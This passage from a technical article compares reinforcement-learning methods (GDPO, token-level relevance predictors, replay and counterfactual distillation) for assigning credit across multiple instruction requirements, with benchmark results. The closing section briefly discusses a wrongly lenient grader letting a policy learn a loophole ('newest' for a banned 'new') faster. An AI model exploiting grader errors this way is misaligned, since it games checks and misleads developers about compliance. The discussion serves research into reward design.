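Opposite results can still cancel. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and state that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. The normalized values for each reward are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they sum to zero for every response.

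The first test of GDPO involved calling software tools, with one reward for the format and one for the correct call. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less. With the smaller model, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation produced no correctly formatted outputs.

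In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons and were more accurate in 10. With GDPO, the policy still learned the easier reward first. Giving the length reward only to correct answers addressed this better than lowering its weight, and raised GDPO's accuracy on one set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

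Those tasks had only two or three rewards. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from GDPO on instructions with five to thirteen requirements. Averaged over seven scores and five training runs, Qwen3-4B reached 61.4 with GDPO and 61.1 with GRPO, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.7 with GDPO and 56.5 with GRPO. GDPO also gives every word in a response the same advantage, so B's −0.15 applies to both "chlorine" and "new".

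### A model that predicts the responsible words

*Rubrics to Tokens* trains a second model to predict how relevant each token in a response is to a given requirement, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model takes the prompt, the requirement and the response as input.

The training prompts came from Tülu 3 and HiR-16K. The predictor has to identify the relevant words even when a response breaks a requirement, so the researchers also needed failing responses. They had a language model either make compliant responses fail with as few changes as possible or write new responses without seeing the requirement. A strong language model then marked the relevant passages. The researchers trained one predictor from Qwen3-4B-Base and another from Llama-3.2-3B-Base.

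During reinforcement learning, each token's relevance to a requirement counts as positive if the response meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The method normalizes these values within the response, much as GRPO normalizes rewards within a group. It then averages the results over all the requirements and adds half of that average to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_{\text{response}} + 0.5\,\hat A_{\text{token},\,t}$$

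Suppose the water-filter text has 70 tokens, and the predictor gives "new" a relevance of 1 to the ban and every other token 0. Normalization gives "new" a value of −8.3 and the others +0.12. After averaging over six requirements and halving, these become −0.69 and +0.01. In the first example group, B's advantage was +0.45. If we ignore what the other five requirements add, "new" would get −0.24 and every other token +0.46, so the policy would learn to drop "new" and keep the rest.

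The penalty depends on the length of the text. A single marked token among *T* tokens gets −√(*T* − 1) before averaging, so the same mistake in a text ten times as long would get about three times the penalty.

The researchers also tried normalizing over all the responses in a group together, which lets long responses dominate the mean and standard deviation. Normalizing within each response did better on 20 of 21 scores.

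The table compares the method with plain GRPO. Each score averages the share of prompts fully met on IFEval, IFBench and AdvancedIF with the accuracy on MulDimIF.

| Model | Response-level reward | Plain GRPO | With token-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fractional | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All-or-nothing | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fractional | 51.1 | 54.2 |
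| Llama-3.2-3B | All-or-nothing | 50.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fractional | 46.3 | 51.0 |

Token-level credit improved all 24 underlying scores, by 2.5 points on average. The last row inflates the average because accuracy in its baseline run dropped sharply during training. Without that row, the average gain is 2.1 points. Running the predictor added 8.5% to the computing time of the reinforcement learning, not counting labelling data and training the predictor.

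The method did less well in a later test, when Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran it as a baseline on seven benchmarks in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*. On Qwen3-4B it averaged 62.5, while plain GRPO averaged 62.8 with the all-or-nothing reward and 62.4 with the fractional reward. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it averaged 37.7, while plain GRPO averaged 37.5 with the all-or-nothing reward and 41.7 with the fractional reward. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to be the reason, since Zheng, Yu and several of their colleagues also worked on *Rubrics to Tokens*.

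### Finding the words by replaying the response

Other methods avoid a trained predictor by using a language model's own probabilities. They feed a finished response back through the model under two prompts and compare its predictions at each token. If only one prompt bans "new", the predictions should differ most where the text reads "Its new cartridge". Each replay takes one forward pass, which is much faster than writing a new response because the model processes the whole text at once.

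| Method | Prompts compared | Extra computation | Models trained | Average gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoRT* (2026) | With all the requirements and with none | One forward pass per response | Several instruction-tuned models | 4.4 points over GRPO |
| Zhai and colleagues | With all the requirements and with one removed | Training steps 10–20% longer than GDPO's | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 and 0.7 points over GDPO |
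| Zhu and colleagues | Ordinary prompt and the same with one requirement added | At most two forward passes per response | Qwen3-8B | 4.2 points over GRPO without the division |
| Zheng and colleagues | With all the requirements and with one removed | One more teacher pass per requirement | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-4B | 3.8 and 2.4 points over plain distillation |

The gains are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks and baselines differ.

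*CoRT* is the simplest of these methods. It compares each token's probability with and without the full list of requirements and turns the differences into weights within fixed bounds. It then multiplies the response's single GRPO advantage by each token's weight. Zhu and colleagues point out that the weights are always positive, so every token keeps the sign of the overall advantage. If B's advantage is positive, the method can change how strongly it reinforces "new" but can't penalize the word.

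Other projects' experiments have not reproduced the 4.4-point gain. Zhai and colleagues measured averages slightly below GRPO's for both of their models (60.8 against 61.1, and 56.4 against 56.5). Zhu and colleagues found a gain of 0.4 points on medical and science questions.

Zhai and colleagues keep the requirements separate by combining replay with GDPO. They normalize each requirement's result within the group, then replay the response once with the full prompt and once with that requirement deleted. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones, measures the relevance *q<sub>t</sub>* of each token. With *q̄* as the average over the response, the token's weight is

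$$w_t = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

Half of each requirement's credit is therefore spread evenly and half follows relevance. The weights average 1, so the total credit stays the same.

In the group of A, B, C and E, the banned word contributed −1.73 to B's total under GDPO, and the tone and explanation together contributed +1.58. If "new" is ten times as relevant to the ban as the average token, its weight is 5.5. Its advantage becomes about −7.9, while the other tokens get about −0.04 instead of −0.15. (The example spreads the credit for tone and explanation evenly and leaves out a later cap on large values.)

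A requirement needs no replay when every response in the group gets the same verdict on it, so replays add little computation. The clearest improvement over GDPO was on IFBench, where the share of prompts with every requirement met rose by 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Each gain is a little more than two standard errors across the five runs. IFEval scores hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.8 points on MulDimIF.

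Zhu and colleagues use a similar measure but replay each response only for the two requirements that contributed most to its advantage, in either direction. Including every requirement added at most half a point. Because they distribute credit before adding it up, "new" can get a penalty even when B's total is zero. They trained on medical and science questions with checklists, using GPT-OSS-120B as the grader both in training and for most of the evaluation. But the policy also gained 3.8 and 2.8 points on two sets of exam-style questions, where a lenient grader is less of a concern.

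The fourth method doesn't grade responses during training. Zheng and colleagues use *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to match the token probabilities of a fixed teacher. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates how probable each token is under the full prompt and with each requirement removed in turn. For token *t*, the signal for requirement *i* is

$$\delta_i(t) = \log P(y_t \mid \text{all requirements}) - \log P(y_t \mid \text{all except } i)$$

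If the ban lowers the teacher's probability for "new" from 5% to 0.1%, δ is about −3.9. The method adds up these signals over all requirements, limits the sum to between −5 and 5, doubles it, and adds it to the usual distillation reward.

The teachers were a 7-billion-parameter and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each already trained with GRPO and the all-or-nothing reward. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 47.6 with plain distillation to 51.4 for the Qwen2.5-1.5B student, and from 61.9 to 64.3 for the Qwen3-4B student. The researchers had used three of these benchmarks to choose the method's settings, and the gains on the other four were 3.1 and 1.4 points. Each training step takes more computation, but the students needed far fewer steps and matched plain distillation with about 30% and 53% of its total computation.

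Separating the requirements accounts for only part of this gain. When Zheng and colleagues removed all the requirements at once, which takes just two teacher passes, the smaller student still reached 50.5.

### Does every requirement have a location?

Token-level credit assumes that some words matter more to a requirement than others, and putting the credit on the wrong words can do more harm than spreading it evenly. When Zhu and colleagues kept the same weights but shuffled them among the tokens of each response, the average score fell from 64.5 to 53.1, below the untrained model's 55.3. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, random relevance scores lowered Qwen3-4B's IFEval score to 70.4, compared with 83.0 for plain GRPO, which spreads credit evenly.

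How well replay locates the words that satisfy a requirement depends on the requirement. Zhai and colleagues tested this on 192 responses from each of two models, using requirements whose checks depend on a known part of the text. A required closing phrase made up about 4% of the tokens but received about 40% of the replay distance. Keywords received about three times their share of the tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, bullet points received only slightly more than their share, with 86% of the tokens and 89% of the distance.

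A requirement can also fail because something is missing. In one example from *Rubrics to Tokens*, a response has to begin with "My Answer:" but begins with "Answer:". The predictor gives low relevance to the whole text, so no token receives much of the penalty. Replay can do better because it also reflects what the model would have written instead. When a response lacked the required quotation marks, the largest difference was on its first token.

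The announcement's word limit is harder to locate. A 130-word text passes the limit at word 121, but the fault may lie in a digression near the start. The formal tone is a mixed case, since "Hey folks" is a local fault, whereas a consistently formal text owes its tone to nearly every sentence. The methods treat such requirements differently:

- The predictor in *Rubrics to Tokens* marks every token when a requirement covers the whole text, such as writing only in capitals. Normalization within the response then cancels the token-level credit, leaving only the ordinary advantage.
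- Zhai and colleagues state that their method can't localize response length, so it keeps GDPO's uniform credit.
- Zhu and colleagues give nearly equal weights to all tokens if adding the requirement changes the predictions evenly. Their proof that the method puts less credit on irrelevant words assumes that the response contains some.
- *CoRT* never separates the requirements, so a word limit affects the same set of weights as everything else.
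- Zheng and colleagues use no verdict that the method could spread evenly. It depends on the teacher's predictions changing somewhere, perhaps at the point where the text ends. Their limit on extreme values exists partly because the marker that ends a response can produce them, so it might also weaken the signal for a word limit.

The cancellation in *Rubrics to Tokens* works only if the relevance scores are exactly equal. If they differ slightly, dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies the differences, much as GRPO does with nearly equal rewards. The published formula has no safeguard against this, though the code may include one.

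Even when the predictions change sharply at one word, that word may not be responsible for the result. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), a study of long reasoning in mathematics, found that large changes often fall on surface wording that could easily be replaced.

It therefore gives the most sensitive tokens less credit, the opposite of what the other replay methods do, and still improved on GRPO. Both findings can be right, because the choice between "so" and "hence" rarely matters in a proof, while many hard requirements, such as a ban on the word "new", are about surface wording.

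### When the verdict is wrong

In all of these methods except distillation, the grader's verdict determines whether a requirement earns credit or a penalty, and the token weights determine only which tokens receive it. If the verdict is wrong, the method assigns the wrong credit or penalty to more precisely chosen tokens.

When the earlier check wrongly passes "newest", GRPO spreads the undeserved credit over the whole announcement. A replay method would probably detect that the ban changes the prediction at "newest" and put extra credit on that word, so the policy could learn the loophole faster. Zhai and colleagues warn that more efficient training also makes it easier to optimize a badly specified reward. They used only exact checks for instruction following and list rewards from model graders as future work.

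Zheng and colleagues avoid grading errors during distillation, but the student model depends on how the teacher interprets each requirement. If the teacher treats "newest" as acceptable, the student gets no penalty for it. The teacher also learned from graded responses, so it can pass earlier grading errors on to the student.
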